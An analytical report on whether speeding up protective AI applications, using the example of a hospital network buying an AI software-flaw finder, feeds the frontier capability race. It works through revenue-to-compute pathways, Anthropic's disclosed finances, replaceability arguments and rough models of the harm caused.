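# Whether speeding up beneficial AI deployment feeds the race for more capable AI

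## What selective acceleration is, and what it would mean for it to backfire

Selective acceleration means speeding up chosen AI applications, such as cyber defence or medical research, without aiming to speed up AI in general. It appeals to people who fear what advanced AI could do but doubt that anyone can stop its development, so they want protective abilities to arrive before dangerous ones.

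Protective applications often run on the same models that people fear. A customer who buys an AI tool for a good purpose pays a company that is also building its next, more capable model. Critics therefore suspect that selective acceleration also advances the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of surpassing them. Many of them worry in particular about a capability race, in which companies or states compete to build more capable AI first and each has a reason to trade safety for speed.

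### A hospital network buys a flaw-finding tool

Suppose a hospital network adopts an AI tool for finding and fixing software flaws. The tool searches the network's code and settings for places where an intruder could get in, may write a working attack to check that a flaw is real, and then produces a report. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the source code, it tries to attach a candidate patch to each report, with a label showing whether a model wrote or reviewed the patch, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic unveils new powerful AI that finds software flaws*. Engineers check the patch and install it when the wards can spare the system. Installation is slow because hospitals run a lot of old software from outside suppliers, can rarely switch it off, and have thin or negative margins, as a technology chief explained in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be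 ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*.

Epic, a large supplier whose MyChart software hospitals and clinics across the United States use to manage more than 320 million patient records, recently did something close to this. It ran Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, over its code and found flaws its staff had missed. In some configurations an outsider could have opened records without leaving a trace in the audit logs, according to Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026). Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, said the company had paused hundreds of projects and the repairs would take about six more weeks. A day later a spokeswoman said the development schedule had not changed since August, so the size of the pause is hard to judge. Nobody at Epic claimed that a breach had occurred.

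The audit was partly a rehearsal of an attack. Epic used Mythos to test how intruders might reach confidential records with open-source AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Epic’s AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*. Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning it serves both protection and attack, and defenders have to practice attacking a system to learn how to protect it. The hospital network hopes to gain resilience, which in this debate means society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm caused by people using AI or by AI systems themselves.

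Anthropic first released Mythos only to vetted defenders, an approach known as staged access. Its programme for this, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with large technology and finance firms. Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida complained to Becker's Hospital Review that healthcare seemed to be missing from the partner list.

### Three speeds

People who argue about "speeding up AI" can mean at least three things, and the hospital case keeps them apart fairly well.

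The frontier also has a speed, which is how fast the best models improve. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of skill with software vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's next-best model scored 66.6%, according to company figures reported by TechSpot. Developers make gains like this partly by using research compute, the computing power for running experiments and training new models.

Deployment means putting AI systems to real use, and it can move much faster or slower than the development of more capable systems. Its speed depends on procurement rules, budgets, trust and staff time. Deployment uses inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models for users. A hospital that signs its contract for an AI system in spring instead of autumn speeds up deployment, even if no model improves that year.

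Another relevant date is when a particular application becomes good enough for a particular job. A general model may be able to find software flaws in principle long before anyone has built a version that works with hospital records software, produces reports an overworked IT department can act on, and passes legal review. Money and effort can bring that date forward by months without any change in the underlying model.

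Selective acceleration tries to make a chosen AI application arrive sooner, often by pushing deployment in one sector. Its supporters intend to leave the speed of frontier development unchanged, but whether they succeed is an empirical question. Pacing, by contrast, means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up. A person can consistently favour both.

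### From Bostrom to Forethought

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the older, broader idea "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom (2002) doubted that anyone could prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had offensive capabilities. For biotechnology, he wanted more work on vaccines, drugs, sensors and protective gear, and as much delay as possible for biological weapons. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he offered this policy as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

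Bostrom also covered cases like the flaw-finder. He wrote that developments that help offence and defence equally were "neutral" for security, but an advantage if countries "we identify as responsible" made them. So from the start, the idea of selective acceleration included a concern with who gets ahead.

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks sorting technologies into defensive and offensive is harder than it looks. A missile shield seems defensive, but it also makes a first strike less risky for the country that has it. Even vaccines can help an aggressor who withholds them from the other side. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) reports that well-informed people often call the same technology "obviously" defensive and "obviously" offensive. He therefore favors continuing to re-examine what counts as protective, which seems right for a tool that finds ways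 into hospitals.

The idea reached a much larger public through Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain. In 2023 he published an essay, "My techno-optimism", in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, as Fortune (2023) reported. Buterin called his position d/acc, which he later expanded in *d/acc* (2025) as decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He argues that people should build technologies that favour the defender, without giving more power to central authorities. Bostrom had listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, whereas Buterin worries that central authorities are often the source of the danger.

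The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that building good things might be enough with fifty years to prepare, but strong AI could be three years away, so somebody has to slow the bad things too. In reply, he discussed legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. His reply restored the part of Bostrom's policy about slowing harmful technologies, which Buterin had left vague in 2023.

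The research organisation Forethought concentrated on accelerating beneficial applications rather than delaying dangerous ones. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes speeding up AI applications for forecasting, negotiation, treaty verification, safety research and information security. People can do this by collecting specialised training data, writing tests that grade performance on the task, building better software around existing models, persuading those who control computing power to allocate some of it to these uses, and removing obstacles to adoption such as poor interfaces. One group can often do this alone, while delaying a dangerous application tends to need wide agreement. Forethought holds that even a short head start can matter. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that speeding up tools far from core AI research would barely change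 the general pace of AI development. Forethought would still slow some risky developments, but regards that as less promising and less neglected.

The backfire worry is more pressing in 2025 than it was in 2002 because Forethought picks among uses of a single technology, whereas Bostrom mostly compared separate ones. A government can fund a vaccine laboratory without buying the products of a weapons laboratory, even if the two share some science. But Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a "general-purpose" frontier model, as quoted in TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*, so a hospital that pays to use it for fixing security flaws also funds the rest of the model.

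### How the purchase could reach the frontier

Suppose the hospital network goes ahead.

- **Money.** The fees raise the developer's run rate (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year), which makes research compute easier to finance, and the pool of such customers is growing: in August 2026 Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 for corporate security teams, as Mboizi reported in *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (2026).
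- **Skills.** The flaws that the tool finds and the corrections that engineers make could help to train the next general model, which would be a spillover: skill, data, tools or methods from one application that improve general-purpose models.
- **Dual-use leakage.** Criminals could obtain the tool or find its abilities in an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and frightened defenders might then demand something stronger from the frontier.
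- **Political legitimacy.** A developer can point to the hospitals it has protected when it argues against limits on its next model, and Google has already publicised a critical flaw that its new Gemini 4 Argon found in hospital software, as Bruce reported in *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (2026).
- **Rivalry between states.** If a government pushed all its hospitals and power utilities to adopt such tools, a rival government might see a bid for advantage and spend more on its own frontier models.

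Each route is plausible, but any of them could have almost no effect. The Epic case makes the first and fourth easy to imagine, because a well-known company used a frontier model and the news spread widely. We can't tell from that case whether Anthropic's next model will arrive sooner as a result, or by how much.

### Weak, medium and strong claims

Critics of selective acceleration may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that adoption somewhat speeds up frontier AI development. The second is that this speed-up cancels part of the benefit. The strongest, and the only one that describes a backfire, is that the world ends up less safe than it would have been without the adoption.

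Let B be the risk that the hospitals' adoption removes and C the risk that it adds, through a faster frontier or in any other way. The weak claim is only about speed, so it doesn't specify B or C. The medium claim is that C is above zero but smaller than B, and the strong claim is that C is larger than B. To use invented numbers, if adoption removes ten units of risk and adds three, the critics are right that it adds risk, but total risk still falls by seven units. If it adds twelve, the policy has backfired. Forethought accepts this kind of accounting, and writes in its appendices that any harmful effect on timelines "should be weighed as a cost".

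Much of the argument moves from the weak claim to the strong one without justifying the move. A critic shows that money from useful products reaches frontier laboratories, which is the first step towards the weak claim, and the audience concludes that useful products make the world more dangerous. That conclusion requires at least three more steps: the money has to bring frontier models forward, the lost time has to raise the risk, and the added risk has to exceed what the hospitals gained. Defenders make a similar mistake when they show that C is smaller than B and then argue as if C were zero.

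B and C are both counterfactual quantities, meaning they measure the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. If attacks on hospitals rose in the year after the network adopted its tool, that wouldn't prove a backfire, because attacks might have risen further without the tool. A year with few attacks wouldn't prove success either. And if the network would have bought the same tool six months later anyway, an early push adds only six months of protection, and most of the harm attributable to it shrinks too. Forethought warns that ordinary market forces may swamp a deliberate push. A push that changed nothing would waste money, but it wouldn't count as a backfire.

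The strong claim is also about the world rather than the buyer. Repaired software may make the hospital network much safer, while a frontier model that arrives sooner slightly increases the danger to everyone, including the network's patients. Part of C can arise at the hospital itself through risk compensation, taking more risk because an activity has become safer. A network that trusts its flaw-finder might connect more equipment to the internet and lose some of the protection it gained.

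All this assumes that a faster frontier is bad, which many people don't believe. Hobbhahn and Räuker define AI acceleration loosely as anything that brings forward transformative AI, and they describe four views of it. The strictest is that all acceleration is bad. The second is that acceleration is tolerable as a side effect of useful safety work. The third is that it is acceptable where it lets safety-minded groups control who gets the strongest systems. The fourth is that it is good, because the problem of aligning AI with human goals is solved or will be in time. Hobbhahn and Räuker could not show that any of the first three was clearly better than the others. People are more likely to hold a stricter view if they expect transformative AI soon and are pessimistic about solving alignment.

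In 2002, Bostrom himself thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, because it would help against other dangers and humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. He would not have counted faster progress at the frontier as a harm. Nielsen suspected in 2024 that few people still regarded work towards superintelligence as protective, though he was coming to think it at least plausible that defence might one day depend on it. For someone who holds Bostrom's old view, the weak claim can be true and count in favour of the hospital's purchase, and the medium claim fails insofar as it rests on speed. That person could still fear a different kind of backfire, because a tool that ends up helping criminals break into hospitals does harm whether or not frontier AI advances faster.

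## How revenue from useful applications becomes frontier compute

When the hospital network pays for its flaw-finding tool, the money can lead to more research compute in two ways. After covering the cost of running the tool, the developer may spend some of the fee on experiments and training. The fee also adds a little to the developer's revenue growth, which investors and cloud companies consider when deciding how much money and computing capacity to offer. This second effect accounts for far more compute, but is harder to trace to any one customer.

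Anthropic's finances are the easiest to follow among developers because it had to disclose them before selling shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and updated it a week later with *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

### Where a customer's dollar goes

The developer first pays for the inference compute that handles the customer's requests. The share of revenue left after that is the gross margin. Research compute, salaries and marketing come out of the margin, and if they cost more than the margin covers, investors pay the difference.

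The research group Epoch AI worked through these steps for Anthropic's 2025 accounts, using reports from the news site The Information. Anthropic expected about $4.5 billion of revenue and $9.7 billion of expenses. A gross margin of 40% implies that serving customers cost $2.7 billion, which left $1.8 billion. Training cost $4.1 billion, more than twice the amount left, and staff and other expenses came to $2.9 billion. Epoch calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative" because they rely on second-hand reports of projections.

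The prospectus later showed higher costs than Epoch had estimated. Anthropic spent $12.65 billion in 2025 and took in nearly $4.6 billion in revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Epoch's compute estimate was still fairly close. Its figures for training and serving add up to $6.8 billion, and Anthropic reported $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, so most of the expense that Epoch missed was in other categories.

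Serving customers became much cheaper relative to revenue over the following months. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That left 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing took about another 19 cents. At least 36 cents went to compute for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

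| Spending per dollar of revenue | 2025, from Epoch AI's estimate | First half of 2026, from Tom's Hardware's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 60 cents | 15 cents |
| Research compute | 91 cents | at least 36 cents |
| Everything else | 64 cents | up to 53 cents |
| Total | about $2.15 | about $1.04 |

The research figure for 2026 is Tom's Hardware's own estimate, because Anthropic doesn't publish how it divides its compute. It includes the compute Anthropic's staff use to write code with Claude, so only part of it trains the next model. If the hospital buys through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud, the cloud company also takes a cut of the payment. Anthropic counts the whole bill as revenue and records that cut as an expense, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains.

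These figures are also averages, so they don't show that an extra dollar of revenue from a hospital would add 36 cents of research compute. Anthropic might have bought the same compute anyway.

Anthropic's customers give it a reason to keep training new models as well as some of the money to do it. *Anthropic's S-1*, by the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic stopped training, many customers would presumably leave for a rival with something better, so it may not be able to live off its existing models despite a gross margin of 85%. For that reason, OnlyCFO tried counting half of research spending, an admittedly arbitrary share, as a cost of sales, and the first-half margin fell to about 55.5%.

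### Present revenue and expected revenue

On Epoch AI's figures, revenue from customers could have covered less than half of Anthropic's 2025 training costs, even if the company had spent nothing on staff. OpenAI was in a similar position, with $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs in 2025. Those numbers come from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. Two Chinese developers were even further from covering their costs with revenue. Epoch found in their listing documents that MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first three quarters of 2025 and earned $53 million, while Z.ai spent $183 million in half a year and earned $27 million.

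Investors made up the difference because they expected much larger revenue later, so customers' fees mostly did not pay for the training chips in 2025. Critics of selective acceleration don't need to claim that they did, however. Even if a hospital's fee pays for very little, the sale can still matter as evidence to investors that more hospitals will buy.

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic's revenue had grown enough to roughly cover its running costs, including research. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, when the company made its first operating profit, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Over the half-year, operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its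 founding and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so most of the investors' money was unspent.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion and its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed its $567 million operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. The quarterly accounts are unaudited.

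Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for that quarter, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives a figure from Anthropic's own accounts of $18.8 billion for the first nine months, and subtracting the first half leaves about $9.9 billion for the quarter. If research and internal use took the same share as in the first half, they accounted for at least $6.5 billion of the quarter's total. That is well above the $4.1 billion that Epoch estimated for training in all of 2025, although the newer figure covers more kinds of work.

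### How growth turns into long contracts

Investors value a fast-growing company mostly on what they think it will earn. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss* puts Anthropic's valuation at roughly $965 billion in May 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors later valued the company at about $2 trillion, then cut that to $1.5 trillion within a week, after Anthropic disclosed some financial details at an investor event. Slower growth may explain the cut, since revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and only 47% in the third. But AI shares were falling worldwide at the time, so the episode is weak evidence about how closely the valuation follows sales.

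A higher valuation lets a company raise more money while selling a smaller stake. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times) reported that the company expected to receive about $79.4 billion. That would pay for about two years of compute at the third-quarter rate. The share price then rose by more than a third on the first day of trading. Anthropic gets no money when investors trade its existing shares, but a higher price would help it raise more if it sold new ones.

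Revenue growth also helps a developer commit to buying computing capacity years ahead. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion six months later, as its revenue grew rapidly, Tom's Hardware found. With leases and later deals included, the total reached about $895.4 billion by early November, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months of the end of September, CNN Chile reported. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualized, was about $68 billion, so if sales stopped growing, the coming year's commitments alone would use up all of its revenue. Understanding AI calculates that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup the whole amount.

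A signed contract gives a cloud company a better reason to build a data centre and something to show its lenders. Lenders matter more than they used to because the largest cloud and technology companies are running out of spare cash. These companies were on course to make nearly $700 billion in AI-related capital investments in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, and lenders and investors would also need to believe in future AI revenue.

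Several companies both invest in Anthropic and help supply its compute. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic rents, agreed to buy $10 billion of its shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Some of the money that suppliers invest can therefore come back to them as payment for compute. This can't continue indefinitely without customers from outside the group, so payments from hospitals, banks and software firms matter even when they are small compared with the investments.

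Many of the contracts also commit Anthropic to paying even if customer demand is weak. It owes Google and Amazon minimum payments regardless of how much capacity it uses, Tom's Hardware reports, although it can leave its large deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 90 days' notice after early 2027. If investors and cloud companies were too optimistic about medical and office uses in 2026, and demand disappointed in 2028, Anthropic would still be paying for the chips and, if it stayed solvent, could switch many of them to training. Investment made in the hope of useful applications could then increase frontier compute even if the applications failed.

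Extra revenue might do less than this for two reasons. One is that money may not be what Anthropic lacks. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. If a company has more than $130 billion available and still can't get enough chips, another few million dollars from hospitals won't buy many more chips this year, though the money could support larger orders for later years.

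A company could also choose not to spend the money on advancing the frontier faster. After the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. But thezvi reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic won't pace frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic has already signed for the compute, which would make a long pause expensive.

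### When customers and researchers need the same chips

Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its capacity in any given month is nearly fixed. In its prospectus, quoted by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says it manages this capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It also says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. A chip being used to search a hospital's code for flaws can't train a new model at the same time. In the short run, then, a burst of deployment might slightly slow frontier development before the revenue pays for more chips.

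There is little sign that serving customers took compute away from research on a large scale at Anthropic. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, revenue grew fourteenfold, yet Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers went from at most 44% of compute spending to at most 27%. Spending on compute for research and internal use rose about fivefold. Researchers might have had more compute without those customers, but Anthropic would have had much less money to buy it. The share spent on serving customers may be low partly because Anthropic was short of compute and couldn't serve everyone who wanted to pay.

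Anthropic can also avoid the trade-off by renting compute at short notice, as it did with the $5.0 billion in the third quarter. This costs significantly more than compute under its long contracts, so each extra customer contributes less to research. It also usually leaves less compute for somebody else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, from Musk's company, then called xAI. The price, which included part of a second site, was up to $15 billion a year. Because xAI was also building frontier models, the frontier as a whole gained less than Anthropic did, and perhaps nothing, depending on which company would have made better use of the chips.

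The shortage also affected other renters. Epoch reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and it thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Axios reported in April that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. While supply is this tight, some of the new revenue raises the price of existing chips instead of increasing the number that manufacturers make.

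### The labs' share of the world's AI compute

Frontier developers' current share of compute matters because a company with a small share can expand by outbidding other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference. OpenAI and Anthropic combined probably used 15% to 20%. With xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably still below half.

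Epoch describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual data work. The OpenAI estimate is the firmest, because the company disclosed its data centres' power capacity, which Epoch converted into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Google and Meta are harder to estimate, since they also use chips for cloud customers, advertising and social media feeds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives Google DeepMind 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The world total is uncertain too, because nobody outside the industry knows exactly how long new chips sit idle before they are switched on.

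If these estimates are about right, OpenAI and Anthropic can keep growing faster than the chip industry for a few years. Epoch illustrates this with two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and increase theirs a third faster than everyone else. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Revenue helps because it lets them pay more for the same chip than a university or a smaller company can.

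Once leading developers have most of the chips, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total supply. Epoch calculates that fourfold yearly growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy. A dollar of revenue therefore probably buys a leading developer more compute now than it will in a few years, when more of it will go into higher prices.

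Revenue from AI customers matters less for some developers than for others. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses that can pay for frontier research, so a fall in AI sales to hospitals would hardly affect their budgets. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling AI or persuading investors that they will sell it.

### Which uses bring in the money

Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times. Its coding agent, Claude Code, had a revenue run rate of more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, Futurum Group reports. Epoch puts the company's total run rate at $9 billion at the start of that quarter and $30 billion at the end, so Claude Code accounted for somewhere between 8% and 28% of the total. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Free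 Press Journal.

None of these figures separates out health, science or defence, so any share for them is a guess, but the number of large customers gives a rough idea of what is plausible. Anthropic had about $35 billion of revenue in the twelve months to September 2026, and about 250 customers had each paid it $10 million or more. If health, science and defence supplied 5% of that revenue, they would pay $1.75 billion, equivalent to 175 customers paying $10 million each. A few drug companies or defence ministries could pay far more than that each, but hospitals with thin or negative margins mostly couldn't. The three sectors' combined share therefore seems more likely to be a few per cent than a fifth.

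Cyber defence makes it harder to judge how much revenue protective uses bring in, because fixing software flaws is software work. A bank that uses Claude to repair its payment system is doing what supporters of selective acceleration want, but the accounts probably list it as an ordinary coding customer. Protective uses may therefore bring in noticeably more than hospitals, laboratories and armed forces do. Conversely, a drug company that uses Claude to process invoices would count as a health customer without speeding up any medicine.

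Health and science could also matter more to investors than to current sales. On the day of the listing, Amodei spoke about losing his father to a disease that later became curable, and about AI speeding up medical progress. Investors who expect a large business in new medicines may pay more for the shares, and the company can spend that money on compute long before it sells much to hospitals. We can't tell from the share price how much of it depends on that expectation.

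## How much one deployment changes the speed of the frontier

Even if revenue from useful applications pays for a lot of frontier compute, a single purchase may barely change when the next frontier model arrives. Defenders of selective acceleration think this is true of one hospital network, and even of one well-chosen kind of tool.

### Applications near and far from AI research

Forethought separates applications by how close they are to AI research. An automated negotiation tool is far from it because it doesn't help anyone train a better model. The tool could still bring advanced AI forward by adding to excitement about AI and attracting investment. It could also delay advanced AI by occupying talented people who would otherwise do other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small, but it doesn't measure either effect, and they may not be similar in size. An engineer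 who moves to negotiation software slows the frontier only if she would otherwise have worked on frontier AI.

The image generator Stable Diffusion shows how hard it is to judge how much excitement about one deployment speeds up the frontier. *In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 essay, credits it with making the public take deepfakes and the abilities of AI more seriously. A commenter on the essay doubted that Stable Diffusion had made artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, noticeably more likely. The commenter may be right, but such attention also attracts investors.

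Some applications are close enough to AI research to speed it up directly. For example, automating research in one field may help people automate it in another. For these applications, Forethought recommends weighing the benefit of getting the application sooner against how much better off the world would be if nobody pursued it and advanced AI came later as a result. The answer can change over time, since going without a good application does more harm as AI does more of the important work.

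*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 essay, argues that people who fear AI need overwhelming reasons before they deliberately advance its capabilities. In reply, a commenter attempted something like this comparison for safety research, which Forethought wants to automate. The commenter assumed that safety researchers make up 1% to 10% of AI researchers and that their work advances capabilities a tenth as much as direct capabilities work would. They would then cause 0.1% to 1% of capabilities progress. If speeding up capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good, the harm comes to 1% to 10% of the benefit.

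The commenter estimated that safety work advances capabilities about 1% as much as direct work does, but other people in the field seemed to think it advances them equally, or even ten times as much. If it advances them equally, the harm rises to between 10% and 100% of the benefit. If it advances them ten times as much, the harm at least equals the benefit. Nobody has measured how much safety work advances capabilities, so the comparison mostly shows where people disagree.

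### If somebody else would have built it

Defenders also appeal to replaceability, the idea that an action changes little if somebody else would soon have done the same. People have debated this at length in the case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Some researchers worked on RLHF to make AI safer, and OpenAI then used it in ChatGPT. The safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that others would increasingly have developed it anyway.

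A critic replied that if this was true, the safety researchers' work on RLHF had made no difference, and if it was false, they had sped up AI. The answer was that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". This seems right, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. Someone defending a push for a protective tool can't claim both that the push will bring the tool a year earlier and that it has no effect on the frontier because the tool was coming anyway.

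It's hard to tell, even in hindsight, what would have happened otherwise. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without the earlier safety work. Another pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained with the next best method and was much less usable. If that guess was correct, RLHF made a difference.

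Forethought's second appendix explains how replaceability can reduce the benefits. Companies may already be pursuing the best opportunities in an application, so a deliberate investment may displace one that a company would have made. In that case, the application returns to its old path once the extra funding stops. Later automation may also let anyone copy the work cheaply, or a new generation of AI may make it obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation tools.

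The time a push can gain therefore depends on the market. Forethought thinks the most obviously lucrative applications might arrive only weeks or months sooner, while neglected ones could come many months or even years sooner. A flaw-finder for hospitals probably falls in between. Banks and software companies will pay for the general tool, but few suppliers will hurry to adapt it to old hospital software for customers with thin margins.

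A push can still be worthwhile if the market takes a year or two to catch up, if the head start comes at a crucial time, or if early progress makes later progress easier. Forethought also favours applications that companies have little reason to fund, and work that is slow to automate because it needs human participants or biological experiments. The benefits of these projects are harder to replace, and the projects probably bring frontier developers little revenue. But Forethought also suggests demonstrating an application's value so that the market takes it up. If that works, it attracts investment, which Forethought thinks is one way even a peripheral application can speed up AI.

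Because computing power is currently scarce, the harm from a sale is more likely than the benefit to occur even if the sale doesn't happen. If the hospital network doesn't buy, another customer may well use the same capacity, for example to write marketing copy. Anthropic's revenue would then hardly change, but the hospital's patients would lose the benefit. The hospital network's purchase could still have some effect on the frontier, because a longer queue of customers may encourage investors.

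### The cost of offsetting a subscription

In 2025 a Claude subscriber tried to estimate how much someone who pays for a chatbot would have to donate to AI safety charities to offset the harm. The subscriber traced one dollar of revenue through four steps.

The first step assumes that a dollar of revenue adds about $7 to a developer's valuation, the typical ratio for start-ups in 2025. Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of 36 times its revenue, but the modeller attributed the difference to hopes for future products. The second step assumes that companies raise capital equal to 5% to 20% of their valuation, so each dollar of revenue brings in between 35 cents and $1.40 of new capital.

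Next, the model divides this capital by the total that frontier companies would spend in 2026, which the modeller put at $66 billion. The modeller started from 2025 fundraising of $40 billion by OpenAI, $13 billion by Anthropic and perhaps $10 billion by xAI, and assumed that these three accounted for half of all spending and that the money would last 18 months. Those assumptions give $84 billion a year rather than $66 billion, and using that figure would lower the final answer by about a fifth.

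The last step multiplies the result by the cost of offsetting the harm done by all the companies together. The modeller guessed that safety groups spend $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough, which puts the cost between $300 million and $10 billion. For example, 70 cents of new capital is one part in 94 billion of the $66 billion. Multiplying that fraction by an offset cost of $5 billion gives a donation of about 5 cents.

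The model's median is close to that, at 6 cents per dollar spent, but its mean is 87 cents because a few very bad possibilities account for most of the average. The model multiplies uncertain inputs, so the result becomes enormous when several of them are high together, while low inputs can only bring it down towards zero. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, as products of this kind often do, about one in eight exceeds the mean and one in twenty exceeds $2.70.

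For a hospital network that spends $2 million a year, the median implies a donation of $120,000 and the mean implies $1.74 million. The mean is the right figure for someone who wants to offset the expected harm, but it is less reliable because it depends on extreme values, for which there is the least evidence.

The spending estimate is now too low, since Anthropic alone spends about $70 billion a year. If frontier companies together spend $200 billion a year, which is a rough guess, the median falls to about 2 cents and the mean to 29 cents.

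The inputs for valuation and fundraising also look different. Anthropic's stock market listing valued the company at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and the company raised about 5% of that valuation. Those ratios give $1.17 of new capital for each dollar of revenue, more than the 70 cents in the example above. But they are averages, so an extra dollar of revenue may not raise the valuation by $22. The model also leaves out the revenue itself, which now covers most of Anthropic's spending.

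The modeller admitted having no real idea what it would cost to offset the harm, and no new data have settled the question. Some of the harm may be impossible to offset with money. In the model, a dollar spent on serving customers also counts the same as a dollar spent on training, and a dollar to Anthropic counts the same as a dollar to a less careful developer.

### From extra compute to days

Days are easier to compare with earlier protection than donations are, so this report makes its own rough estimate below of how many days sooner frontier advances arrive with extra compute.

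Suppose frontier compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and a purchase permanently raises it by a fraction *p*. The frontier then has the compute it would otherwise have had a little later. That interval, in years, is

ln(1 + *p*) / ln(*g*).

If compute grows fourfold a year, 1% more compute moves the curve forward by ln(1.01) / ln(4) = 0.0072 years, or about 2.6 days.

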